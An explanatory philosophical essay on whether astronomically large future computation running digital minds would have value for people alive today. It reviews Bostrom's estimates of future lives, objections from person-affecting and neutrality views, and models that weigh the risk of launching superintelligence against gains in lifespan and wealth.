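# Would vast computation by future digital minds be worth anything to people alive today?

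## How future computation was counted, and why it was said to matter

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer instead of in a living brain. Since the early 2000s several philosophers, most prominently Nick Bostrom, have argued that a civilisation spreading through space could build computers large enough to run enormous numbers of such minds, and that this gives people alive today a strong moral reason to care about the far future. Critics answer that computation so distant in space and time would do nothing for anyone now living, and so has no value that need concern them. The dispute, which belongs to ethics and the philosophy of mind, grew out of calculations about stars and computers.

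### The terms

Engineers might make a digital mind by copying a particular brain or by designing a mind from scratch. To copy a brain, a technique called whole brain emulation, they would scan it in fine detail and reproduce its working structure in software, so that the program responded as the brain would. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain. An emulation of a retired violinist would remember the violinist's concerts and share the violinist's opinions of conductors. A mind designed from scratch, such as an artificial mathematician, would have no human original. Either would count as a digital mind if it could remember, reason and plan, whether or not it felt anything.

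An operation is one elementary step of a computer, such as adding two numbers. Operations per second measure a computer's capacity, regardless of what the computation is for.

A being has moral status if its interests count in their own right. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while kicking a parked car wrongs at most its owner. Welfare, which a dog has and a car lacks, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it.

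Philosophers also distinguish instrumental value from final value. A vaccine has instrumental value because it prevents illness. On most people's view, a child's happy afternoon has final value, meaning that it is good for its own sake. Computation can have instrumental value, for example when it is used to forecast the weather. The argument about digital minds depends on the less familiar idea that some computation could have final value, because running it would amount to somebody living a good life.

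### The 2003 calculation

Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that every year of delay before a technologically advanced civilisation spreads through space means fewer lives worth living. Stars give off energy whether or not anybody uses it, and such a civilisation could use it to sustain a huge population of people living happy lives.

To estimate that loss, Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and estimated that it has about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. He assumed that a planet-sized computer powered by one star would perform 10⁴² operations per second. His *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, a paper of the same period, attributes this figure to Robert Bradbury, who offered it as a rough estimate for a computer with about the mass of a large planet. Such estimates usually assume a Dyson sphere, a structure of solar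 collectors surrounding a star. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) notes that many authors have imagined a Dyson sphere as a computer. Bradbury's variant, the Matrioshka brain, nests several shells so that each runs on the waste heat of the one inside it.

The other number Bostrom needed was the computing cost of a mind, and here the simulation paper gives two methods. One starts from a piece of nervous tissue that scientists already understand, the part of the retina that sharpens contrast, works out what a computer would need to do the same job, and scales up to the whole brain. The answer is about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The other method multiplies the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, by how often they fire, and gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. In *Astronomical Waste* Bostrom used the top of that range. The rest is multiplication and division:

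- 10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star = 10⁵⁵ operations per second
- 10⁵⁵ operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ per mind = 10³⁸ minds running at the same time

If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century contains about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹.

Bostrom also gave a lower figure for readers who doubt that minds can run on computers. If about 10¹⁰ biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would still mean more than 10¹³ lives lost. The digital figure is larger by a factor of 10¹⁵. Most of the "waste" therefore depends on counting digital lives, but the loss is enormous even without them.

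The computation needed to simulate a brain is the least certain of the physical inputs, and estimates have not become much more precise since. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which measures civilisations by their computing capacity, reports published values from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second and adopts 10¹⁶, explaining that researchers have no agreed way to decide which neural events count as operations. The uncertainty makes little difference to the argument. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, cites an estimate that around 100 billion (10¹¹) people have ever lived. If a mind needed a thousand times more computation than Bostrom allowed, 10³⁸ lives per century would become 10³⁵, which is still 10²⁴ times the number of people who have ever lived.

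*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses the "brain-equivalent" as a convenient unit of measurement. It expressly does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a human mind, since an emulation would also need the right structure and data. Bostrom's division by 10¹⁷ gives the number of minds the hardware could support if somebody had the software. He also supposed that it would take little extra computing to simulate an environment in enough detail for the minds to have experiences indistinguishable from typical human ones. Experience enters the calculation through that supposition, not through the count of operations.

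Bostrom was explicit about some of the ethics. The conclusion does not require utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, nor the view that pleasure is the only good; someone who values friendship, character or the appreciation of beauty can reach it too. What it does require is that value adds up across people, so that one person's good life does not count for less because many others have good lives, and that a good life counts the same whenever it happens. Bostrom thought that even these conditions could bend somewhat. If variety is part of what makes a future good, for example, extra lives may add less and less variety, but the total can still be vast so long as some important part of the good keeps accumulating. (The paper has a separate argument about people who already exist.)

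### The 2014 calculation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence, Bostrom also included other galaxies and gave a total over the lifetime of the stars instead of a rate of loss.

The total depends first on how many stars a civilisation could reach. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so a faster civilisation could reach more of them. Bostrom estimated that self-replicating probes travelling at between 50% and 99% of the speed of light could reach roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued in *Eternity in six hours* that such journeys are feasible, and that a civilisation able to settle other stars could settle other galaxies too. The calculation assumes that no other civilisation has already claimed those stars.

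This estimate again has a biological version, which assumes that one star in ten has a planet people could inhabit or make habitable, and that each planet supports a billion people for a billion years. With lifespans of a century, that is 10¹⁶ lives per planet, and 10¹⁹ planets give 10³⁵ lives. Newberry regards this as extremely conservative, because a billion people is fewer than almost all estimates of what the Earth alone can support. Bostrom also thought the figure far too low, and mentioned rotating space habitats as one way to raise it by many powers of ten.

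For the digital version, Bostrom assumed that a Dyson sphere would capture each star's power. The Sun's output is about 10²⁶ watts. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A computer working close to that limit on the power of one star could perform around 10⁴⁷ operations per second. Across 10²⁰ stars, that makes 10⁶⁷ operations per second, or 10⁸⁵ operations in total if a typical star shines for 10¹⁸ seconds.

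Bostrom then estimated how many operations a life would take. The book uses an estimate of 10¹⁸ operations per second for an emulation, ten times the 2003 figure. At that rate, 100 subjective years, meaning years as the emulated mind experiences them, would take about 10²⁷ operations. A faster computer would run those years in less clock time but perform the same number of operations, so Bostrom could divide total operations by operations per life without knowing the computer's speed. Dividing 10⁸⁵ by 10²⁷ gives 10⁵⁸ lives. *Superintelligence 8*, an online guide to the chapter, gives the same pair of figures.

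Bostrom called the result a lower bound. Colder computers, reversible computing (which avoids erasing bits and so escapes the Landauer limit) or energy from sources other than starlight could all raise it. But the result could also be too high. At 10⁴⁷ operations per second, each operation uses about as much energy as erasing a single bit, whereas an ordinary processor erases a great many bits when it multiplies two long numbers. If the 10¹⁸ operations per second of an emulation are more like those multiplications, the number of lives falls by several powers of ten.

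Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, gives a similar estimate in *Cosmic endowment*, which shows roughly how much such figures change with their inputs. The estimate is in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to a year of life in full health.

| | *Astronomical Waste* | *Superintelligence* | Arbital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | about 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations per second, per star | 10⁴² | 10⁴⁷ | 10⁴² |
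| Operations per second, per mind | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Result | 10³⁸ lives per century | 10⁵⁸ lives in all | 10⁵⁴ life years in all |

Arbital's total is about 10⁵² century-long lives, a millionth of Bostrom's. Most of the gap comes from Arbital's use of an older, lower figure for what a star-powered computer can do. The entry calls the exercise "extreme handwaving" and expresses doubt that 100 operations per second, its allowance for each synapse, would be enough for a faithful simulation.

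Newberry bases a figure for the Solar System on energy use instead of counting operations. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If computers could turn sunlight into conscious life as efficiently as the brain turns food into it, 1% of the Sun's output, around 10²⁴ watts, would sustain close to 10²³ digital lives at a time. The Sun's full output would sustain about 10²⁵, the same number *Astronomical Waste* implies for each star. *Superintelligence* implies 10²⁹ per star, which leaves a few thousandths of a watt per mind, so its larger total depends on hardware thousands of times more energy-efficient than the brain.

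All these are estimates of how many lives there could be. Newberry stresses that Bostrom's figures are not estimates of how many lives to expect, which depends on how likely anyone is to build such a civilisation.

### Why so many operations would be a big deal

After estimating 10⁸⁵ operations, Bostrom granted that it "might not be immediately obvious to some readers" why the ability to perform that many is a big deal, and he offered two comparisons to put the number in context.

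One comparison is with the number of operations it would take to simulate everything nerve cells have done since they first evolved on Earth. Bostrom had estimated that number earlier in the book, and 10⁸⁵ is far larger. The comparison shows how big 10⁸⁵ is, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to want the operations performed, just as learning that a warehouse could hold every book ever printed doesn't give anyone a reason to fill it.

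The other comparison is with human lives. If the computers ran human emulations who lived rich, happy lives and interacted in virtual environments, Bostrom wrote, the 10⁸⁵ operations would support 10⁵⁸ lives. If one teardrop of joy represented all the happiness in one such life, the tears would fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia.

This comparison gives the computation moral importance because of what Bostrom stipulates about the lives. Physics gives the energy of a star and the minimum energy a computation needs, and neuroscience gives a rough estimate of how much computation a brain does, but neither gives any reason to think that an emulation would have experiences or a happy life. Bostrom says in the passage that we should countenance digital minds, but leaves the defence of that view for elsewhere. Newberry is more open about the gap. *How many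 lives does the future hold?* explicitly assumes that a "human-life-equivalent" will remain a meaningful moral unit over cosmic timescales, and Newberry warns that even very capable artificial intelligences need not be people in the moral sense.

Converting 10⁸⁵ operations into a number of future lives also assumes that a civilisation would use them to run happy minds. It could instead use them for weather models or proving theorems, or not use them at all.

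Mistakes about these matters would affect the argument more than mistakes about physics. If Bostrom overestimated the number of reachable stars a millionfold, 10⁵⁸ lives become 10⁵², which hardly changes the argument. If emulations feel nothing, and only beings that feel have a welfare, the total welfare is zero however many stars there are. If they feel and are miserable, the same multiplication gives suffering on the same scale. Bostrom acknowledged this possibility by closing the passage with a plea to make sure that the tears "truly are tears of joy". Someone could also accept that all 10⁵⁸ lives would be happy but deny that creating new happy people makes the world better, and estimates of computing power are irrelevant to that disagreement.

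In Bostrom's comparison, the 10⁸⁵ operations matter because the lives of the emulations they would run are valuable in themselves. That value does not depend on the computers doing anything for people on Earth in 2003 or 2014, so the comparison does not show what use the operations would be to those people.

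## The objection, premise by premise

An objector can accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and still see no reason to care about the answer. The short version of the complaint is that so much computing would have no practical value. Spelled out, it becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computation has value that should concern us only if it benefits someone whose benefit gives us reasons to act.
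2. Present people, the human beings alive now, would gain nothing from this computation.
3. Nobody else's benefit gives us reasons, because digital minds would feel nothing, or do not exist yet, or are not our concern.
4. So the computation has no value that should concern us.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false. Premise 1 allows ordinary useful computing to have value, but it rules out value that isn't value to anyone, such as the value a mathematician might see in an elegant proof that no one will ever read.

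Premise 2 looks plausible on Bostrom's figures. Nearly all the operations would happen in other galaxies, spread over about 30 billion years. People alive today who live ordinary lifespans will die before the work has properly started. The premise is less plausible if some of them could become digital minds.

An objector needs only one of the grounds in premise 3, provided it covers every mind the computers would run. The claim that digital minds feel nothing fits awkwardly with the claim that they are not our concern, since people who make the second claim usually assume that these minds do feel something. Still, an objector who cannot decide between the grounds may be confident that at least one is right. The objector also has to account for future biological people, who might use some of the computers to design medicines. The simplest way is to take Bostrom's scenario as he described it,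 with the computers running only digital minds.

The premise that these minds "do not exist yet" is better put as the claim that they will exist only if somebody chooses to run them, and that if nobody does, no one has missed out. The fact that they would live in the future is a poor reason for indifference on its own. An engineer who approves a bridge that will collapse in fifty years wrongs people who are not yet born.

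### What "no practical value" can mean

Somebody who says that the computation has no practical value might mean any of these:

- It is no use to us.
- It is good for no one.
- It is good for the minds it runs, but their good gives us no reason to bring it about.

An objector needs only premise 2 to hold that the computation is no use to us. This claim is only about its instrumental value to people alive today, so the computation could still be wonderful for somebody else. A hospital in a country I will never visit is no use to me, but I can still think it is good for its patients and that I have some reason to give it money.

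"Good for no one" is a larger claim. It needs premise 2, along with the claim that digital minds feel nothing and the assumption that a being without feelings has no welfare. It means that the computation benefits neither us nor anyone inside it. A person can believe the second part even about extremely useful computing. A machine that predicts a hurricane's path may save thousands of lives even if there is nobody inside it to benefit.

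The remaining claim contradicts "good for no one" because it grants that the minds have good lives. It needs one of the other grounds in premise 3, that the minds do not exist yet or that they are not our concern. It does not need premise 2. For example, if a firm could run a contented digital accountant, the owner might see a strong reason to do so because the accounts would get done, but might not count the accountant's contentment as a reason.

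Some of these claims are much closer to the conclusion than others. If the computation is good for no one, the objector needs only premise 1 to complete the argument. If it is good only for minds whose good gives us no reasons, the objector needs premises 1 and 2. But showing only that the computation is no use to us settles nothing about anyone else, so the objector must still defend all of premise 3.

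### Three test cases

A computer that went on working out digits of pi after everyone had died would be no use to us and, if it felt nothing, good for no one. Some people may think mathematical discovery is valuable even with nobody left to learn of it, but I suspect most would see no point in the next digit, or in the next 10⁸⁵ operations. This lends premise 1 some support, but the case resembles Bostrom's future only if digital minds feel nothing. If the computer were conscious and loved its work, it would be much less obvious that the work had no value.

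A thing can be no use to us and still have value that should concern us. Many of the masons who laid the foundations of a medieval cathedral knew they would die before the roof went on, so the finished building would be no use to them. Few people conclude that the masons had no reason to build it. Worshippers not yet born would use it, and that seems reason enough.

An objector has two replies. One is that the masons did gain something, if only wages and the satisfaction of contributing to a great work. *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism* (Bramble, 2023) summarises a more general version of this thought from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, that many of the activities that give our lives meaning depend on our expecting humanity to continue. If that is right, it is harder than it looks to show that something is "no use to us", even if it happens after our deaths. The other reply is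 that the worshippers were going to exist with or without a cathedral, whereas digital minds would exist only if somebody ran them. A reason to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway need not be a reason to create more people.

To test that last point, suppose a simulated town is full of conscious, happy people who will never contact us. The town would be of no use to us, but it would be good for its residents. The only remaining question is whether their happiness gives us a reason to start the program.

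Bramble has a very similar case, the Happiness Wand. Waving the wand creates trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe so remote that nobody can ever visit or communicate with them. If each new happy being adds value to the world, then not waving it would be extraordinarily bad. Bramble thinks it would not be bad at all. People who hold the impersonal view, that an outcome can be better simply because it contains more welfare, disagree, and the case will not persuade anyone who doesn't share Bramble's reaction.

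Changing the story separates the grounds in premise 3. Suppose the town is already running, and a fault is about to fill its residents' lives with pain unless somebody presses a key. An objector who saw no reason to create the residents can see a strong reason to press the key, since they now exist. An objector who thinks digital minds are not our concern sees no reason to press it, and one who thinks they feel nothing sees no pain to prevent. *Digital minds are most of what matters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), relies on the same distinction. It argues that even if there is no reason to create digital minds, it matters that the ones we do create have good lives.

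### Who has pressed each version

Most of the relevant criticism targets longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in our choices, and especially William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Much of it concerns future people in general, with digital minds as the most extreme example.

The claim that the computation is no use to us rarely appears by itself. The closest example is a forum comment by David Mathers, who suggests that people might not bother to colonise space if the distances and costs mean nobody on Earth will ever gain much materially. He is predicting what people will pay for, which leaves open whether the colonies would be good for the people living in them.

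The claim that this computation would be "good for no one" is mostly made conditionally. *P-zombie universe*, another forum post, takes its title from the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but experiences nothing. The post argues that if digital people were like that, filling a universe with happy-seeming simulations would be "at best a morally neutral action", and a massive moral failure if it cost a great deal. It treats the consciousness of digital minds as an open question. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, does the same in *An odd and peculiar ideology*, an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org. Torres complains that longtermists usually tell us nothing about digital people except that they would have happy lives, and adds that a digital world might not be possible.

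The claim with the most philosophical work behind it is that good lives give us no reason to create them. Its usual slogan comes from Jan Narveson, who held in 1973 that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. Steele, in *Neutrality and Longtermism*, sets this beside a passage from Kieran Setiya's 2022 review of MacAskill in *Boston Review*. If neutrality is right, Setiya wrote, the extra lives "don't make the world a better place, all by themselves", and we should care about how well off future people are instead of how many there will be. (The obvious reply, which *Puzzles for Everyone* makes, is that neutrality then ranks a future utopia no higher than a lifeless rock.)

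A reader who replied to *Digital minds are most of what matters* argues from self-interest that humans benefit from a norm of caring about sentient beings because it protects humans too. By precedent, the reader says, the norm covers beings that exist, not ones that merely could. If it required humans to spend everything they have on future digital minds, it would stop being useful to them, and they would weaken it or stop creating such minds. This argument bases moral concern on practical value to humans, which is about as close as anyone comes to saying that digital minds are not our concern. But the reader thinks we probably do have reasons to care about digital beings, only not to the exclusion of everyone else.

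None of these critics makes the whole argument, but Bramble comes closest. Bramble argues against the "Heart of longtermism", Bramble's name for the idea that each new happy being adds value to the world in itself. Creating such a being does not make it better off, Bramble argues, because it would otherwise never have existed, and the non-existent are neither well off nor badly off. So creation benefits nobody, and to many people there seems "nothing of value in actions that benefit no one". This argument combines premise 1 with the better version of "do not exist yet".

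Longtermists can dispute what counts as a benefit. Derek Parfit suggested that coming into existence can be good for a person even though it cannot be better for them than never existing. According to Bramble, however, most longtermists do not rely on this argument. They reject premise 1 outright, saying that the reason to create happy people is that doing so adds welfare to the world, whether or not it benefits anyone.

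Bramble would not accept the objection as it stands, either. He thinks we have reasons to help people who will be alive in 200 years, or in a trillion. He also thinks we have a powerful reason to safeguard humanity's future, because anyone who understood human history and had ordinary feelings would want the story to continue, and we have reason to be people like that. But he denies that the number of happy lives matters in itself.

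Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, attacks Silicon Valley's ideas about the future in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). In a long passage reproduced in the blog post *What do we owe the future, really?* (2026), he describes a cosmos filled with "electronic life" and questions whether it is feasible. He writes that moving human minds into computers is probably impossible, and that conscious AI is more likely but far from certain. He does not make the blunt version of the objection there, since he does not deny that such lives would be worth something if they existed.

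Elsewhere Becker is closer to the objection. In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), he described an outlook that treats the universe as a well of resources, so that any failure to allocate them efficiently is a loss of value. He said that this felt "really alien" to him and missed much of what makes life meaningful and good. At a public event covered by the Harvard Gazette (2025), he said that we are our bodies, and that they are not space suits for our minds. This remark bears on whether present people could ever benefit by becoming digital. In a critical forum summary that shares the title of Becker's book, *More Everything Forever*, Del Río Rodríguez reports that Becker rejects the "total view", on which a population is better the more total welfare it contains, and wants attention to go to people alive now.

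### Two objections that resemble it

Critics often mix this objection with the complaint that nobody can predict the far future. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* mocks a "great digital Valhalla", but much of its case is that history is too turbulent for anyone to steer events thousands of years ahead. According to Del Río Rodríguez, Becker argues that tiny changes in the assumed probabilities produce very different recommendations. Bramble notes that most longtermists accept that we are poor at foreseeing very long-term effects, and so mainly support policies that other people already favour, such as preventing nuclear war.

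The other complaint is that present needs are more urgent. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of Becker's book, describes longtermists asking whether the chance of quadrillions of descendants, some of them uploaded copies, would justify neglecting problems such as climate change. A critic can answer no and still agree that those descendants' lives would be valuable. Bramble considers a philosophical version of this complaint, that existing people's welfare takes priority over any amount of value from creating new people, and sets it aside as ad hoc.

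The Happiness Wand helps to tell the three apart, because it is certain to work and costs nothing to wave. Someone who worries only about prediction, or only that the money should go to people who are poor or sick today, has no objection to waving it. Someone who accepts the numbered argument will still see no reason to wave it.

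## What present people could get from far more computation

Premise 2 of the objection, that people alive now would gain nothing from the computation, is plausible mainly because they seem likely to die too soon to benefit. Whether it is true depends on how long they might live and how much extra resources would help someone who already has plenty.

### Living long enough to use the stars

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom first makes an argument about lives that have not begun, then addresses readers with a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Such readers may care about everyone who exists or will exist anyway, but they see no loss if 10³⁸ lives never start.

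Bostrom argued that if only effects on existing people count, and none of them has a real chance of living until the stars are in use, then the main harm of human extinction is the loss of perhaps 40 years of life per person, on average. About six billion people were alive when he wrote. Leaving the stars unused would not add to that harm. The loss would still be a very large disaster, but he put it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease.

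Bostrom thought it overconfident, however, to treat the chance as negligible. Medicine might learn to halt and reverse ageing, and machine intelligence might bring that about sooner than expected. Technological forecasts have such a poor record that he considered it unreasonable to put the probability of a breakthrough in time for people alive today below about 1%, and 1% of an astronomically large benefit could be astronomical too.

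It is less clear whether the benefit would be that large, and Bostrom gave reasons on both sides. Extra money helps people less and less once they have what they need, and he observed that Bill Gates did not seem to have dramatically greater well-being than many people of far more modest means. But a civilisation able to settle the supercluster might have new ways to turn resources into well-being, such as enlarging people's mental capacities or prolonging their lives indefinitely in subjective time. Bostrom saw no clear reason why benefits like these must level off. If they don't, the expected benefit to people now alive is enormous, even if the chance of receiving it is small.

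Someone who hopes for as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed, since Bostrom estimates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone with a person-affecting view can't accept so long a delay, because everybody they were concerned about may be dead by the end of it. They have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the deaths from old age during any delay.

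Bostrom's figures also show how much the argument depends on the enlarged minds. Dividing 10¹³ stars among six billion people would give each person more than 1,600. If a person could run on a computer at all, a billion subjective years at 10¹⁷ operations per second would take about 3 × 10³³ operations. Giving all six billion people that much life would take about 2 × 10⁴³ operations, which one of Bostrom's star-powered computers could perform in 20 seconds. Almost all of the capacity would therefore remain idle. To use the rest, people would have to live vastly longer or become minds that need far more computing than a human brain.

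### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom returned to the interests of existing people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper about when to build AI that far exceeds human abilities. Such an AI might kill everyone, but it might also cure ageing. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and points out that 170,000 people already die every day.

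His simplest model offers a choice between launching at once and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. (Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference.) With it, he assumes, rejuvenation medicine would hold everybody's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. A person who faced that risk every year could expect to live another 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. If a launch has probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

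(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The highest tolerable risk depends heavily on how many years the medicine adds. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, that risk would be one in three. Gains far beyond 1,400 years hardly matter. An expected lifespan of a billion years would raise the tolerable risk from 97% to just under 100%, because once the gain is large enough, the chance of getting it is nearly all that matters.

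Few people think it is best to launch immediately or never to launch, and most of Bostrom's paper is about waiting while safety research reduces the danger. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best choice under his formula is to wait just under nine years and launch at a risk of 32%. In his analysis, long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety work makes slow but real progress.

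Some versions of the model also assume that each extra year of life adds less value than the one before. In one, a curve from health economics makes 1,400 years about 14 times as good as 40, instead of 35 times, which lowers the tolerable risk in the launch-or-never choice only to 93%. Discounting future years makes a bigger difference: at 3% a year, the tolerable risk is about 44%. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth 32.6 years of undiscounted life and living forever would be worth 33.3, so someone who discounts the future this way has almost nothing to gain from cosmic lifespans.

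Bostrom also considers the "full cup" view that about 70 years fill a life and more years add little. He rejects it and suspects that people who find it plausible are thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age now. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

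If even part of this is right, premise 2 is false as it stands, since more computation could give people alive today centuries of healthy life, though they would gain those years from medicine. Bostrom says that his argument does not need mind uploading, and he sets aside digital minds with moral status as one of several "arcane" topics, along with aliens and infinite ethics. Computers matter in his model only because they help to find treatments, which would not plausibly require a galaxy's worth of computation. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) suggests that all the world's AI chips might perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations per second in 2050. Using Shiller's benchmark of 10¹⁵ for a human brain, that is the computing power of 20 billion brains, more than two for every person alive. It is also less than a ten-thousand-trillionth of what Bostrom allowed for a single star.

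The medicine also would not keep many people alive long enough to see the distant stars in use. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. If the risk of death stayed constant and people lived 1,400 years on average, about four of today's eight billion people would still be alive after 30,000 years. To live until a civilisation had settled other galaxies, people would need something more radical, such as uploading with backup copies, which Bostrom mentions but leaves out of his analysis.

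### Häggström's complaint

The mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, but he criticizes the working paper in *Full speed ahead!* He finds its "single-minded focus on people alive today" out of character for someone whose earlier work did so much to make philosophers care about the far future. Bostrom says openly that he is taking only one perspective. Häggström calls this a deniability clause and accuses him of preparing a motte-and-bailey, in which Bostrom could claim that the world should hurry and, when challenged, retreat to the more modest claim that a certain moral view implies it should.

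Häggström also doubts that the model describes what living people want. He cares about future generations, a concern the model leaves out. Bostrom considers people's concern only for others now alive, and concludes that the wish to protect one's grandchildren from a rushed launch and the wish to save one's grandparents with an early one roughly cancel out. Häggström guesses that if ordinary people were asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most would refuse even 1%. He offers no survey, but it seems unlikely that most would accept 97%. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström admits that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step.

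Other critics point to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, under the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that trade appalling. Bostrom has replied that the model is meant only to show when a launch would raise life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable.

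Bostrom's general reply is that he was isolating one moral perspective. He does not think it is the whole truth, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that if ethics is complicated, it can help to work out the parts one at a time. He also says in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström still has a point about how people will read the paper, because Bostrom gives policymakers the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should move quickly towards the capability and be ready to slow down before using it widely.

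The narrow perspective is right for testing premise 2, though, because the premise is only about people alive now. Häggström's remark about preferences is more relevant here than his complaint about the paper's scope. If people want humanity to flourish after they die, a calculation in years of their own lives leaves out part of what the future could give them.

### What a ten-thousandth would buy

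The medical argument is about the early gains from computation. Carl Shulman and Bostrom made a claim that bears on the rest. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) they discuss "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans can, and compare three ways of dividing the world's resources:

- Humans get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get everything.
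- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For a utilitarian, the last division is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. The authors suggest that, from an ordinary human perspective, it may also be "90+% as desirable" as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. They present the split as a compromise that could appeal to people who disagree about ethics, but add that keeping it stable is the harder problem once one side vastly outnumbers the other.

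If humans can get 90% of the possible benefit from 0.01% of the resources, a compromise would need to set aside very little for them. But the other 99.99% of the resources would then add only 10% of the benefit, which also helps the objector. An objector could argue that present people would gain very little from nearly all of the computation, rather than that they would gain nothing from it.

In a forum post called *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers complains that the authors never explain where the 90% comes from. He supposes they have diminishing returns in mind, so that people who already live extremely well gain little from more resources. He also notices a tension with *Astronomical Waste*, where Bostrom doubted that the benefits of resources must level off in a technologically advanced world. Mathers does not call this a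 contradiction, because both claims are tentative.

The missing argument is easy to try out. Suppose that total wealth grows 10^*k*-fold, that the number of humans stays the same, and that benefit is logarithmic, which means that every tenfold increase in wealth does a person the same amount of good. With all the wealth, humans get *k* of these steps. A 0.01% share is 10⁴ times smaller, so it costs them four steps and leaves *k* − 4. The fraction of the possible gain that they keep is

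(*k* − 4) / *k*

At *k* = 40 this is 90%, which matches the paper's figure. At *k* = 10, when the world is ten billion times richer than today, it is only 60%. At *k* = 4 it is zero, because the world is then ten thousand times richer, and a ten-thousandth of that equals today's wealth.

Whether *k* could be as high as 40 depends on what counts as wealth. If wealth grew as fast as computing, Bostrom's totals would be about large enough for that. Shiller estimates that the AI chips the world now makes in a year can perform roughly 10²² operations per second combined. The supercluster in *Astronomical Waste* could perform 10⁵⁵, which makes *k* 33 and the share kept 88%. *Superintelligence* gives a figure of 10⁶⁷, which makes *k* 45 and the share 91%. A single star could support 10⁴², which makes *k* 20 and the share 80%. So 90% is a reasonable figure for a civilisation spread across galaxies,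 provided that benefit is logarithmic, but it is too high for anything people could build in the next few centuries.

The shape of the benefit curve matters more than *k* does. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use a standard family of curves to ask how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for explosive economic growth. The degree of risk aversion, a single parameter, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When it is 1 or less, benefit rises without limit (at exactly 1, the curve is logarithmic). When it is above 1, benefit has a ceiling. When it is 2, for example, benefit is 1 − 1/*w*, where *w* is wealth as a multiple of today's, so a person with ten times today's wealth already has 90% of the most that extra wealth could ever add.

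The table shows how much of the possible gain over today's level humans would keep with a 0.01% share.

| Growth in total wealth | Linear benefit | Logarithmic benefit | Bounded benefit (1 − 1/*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵-fold | 0.009% | 20% | 90% |
| 10¹⁰-fold | 0.01% | 60% | over 99.99% |
| 10²⁰-fold | 0.01% | 80% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁴⁰-fold | 0.01% | 90% | over 99.99% |

Shulman and Bostrom were too cautious if the benefit people get from more computation is bounded, but they were wrong by a factor of about 9,000 if it grows linearly. In the linear case, humans would have good reason to want every star.

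The value of Bostrom's long shot from 2003 depends on the same curves. If benefit is linear, a 1% chance of becoming 10³³ times richer is as good as becoming 10³¹ times richer for certain. If benefit is logarithmic, that chance is about as good as doubling one's present wealth. On the bounded curve, it is worth a 1% pay rise.

Growiec and Prettner think a bounded benefit is more realistic, because most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1. They warn that nobody knows whether a curve fitted to people's ordinary choices also describes what humanity should risk. They find that if the benefit is bounded, a planner acting for everyone would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might even do without the new AI if the risk could not be removed. The AI can be worth a high risk of extinction only if the benefit is unbounded.

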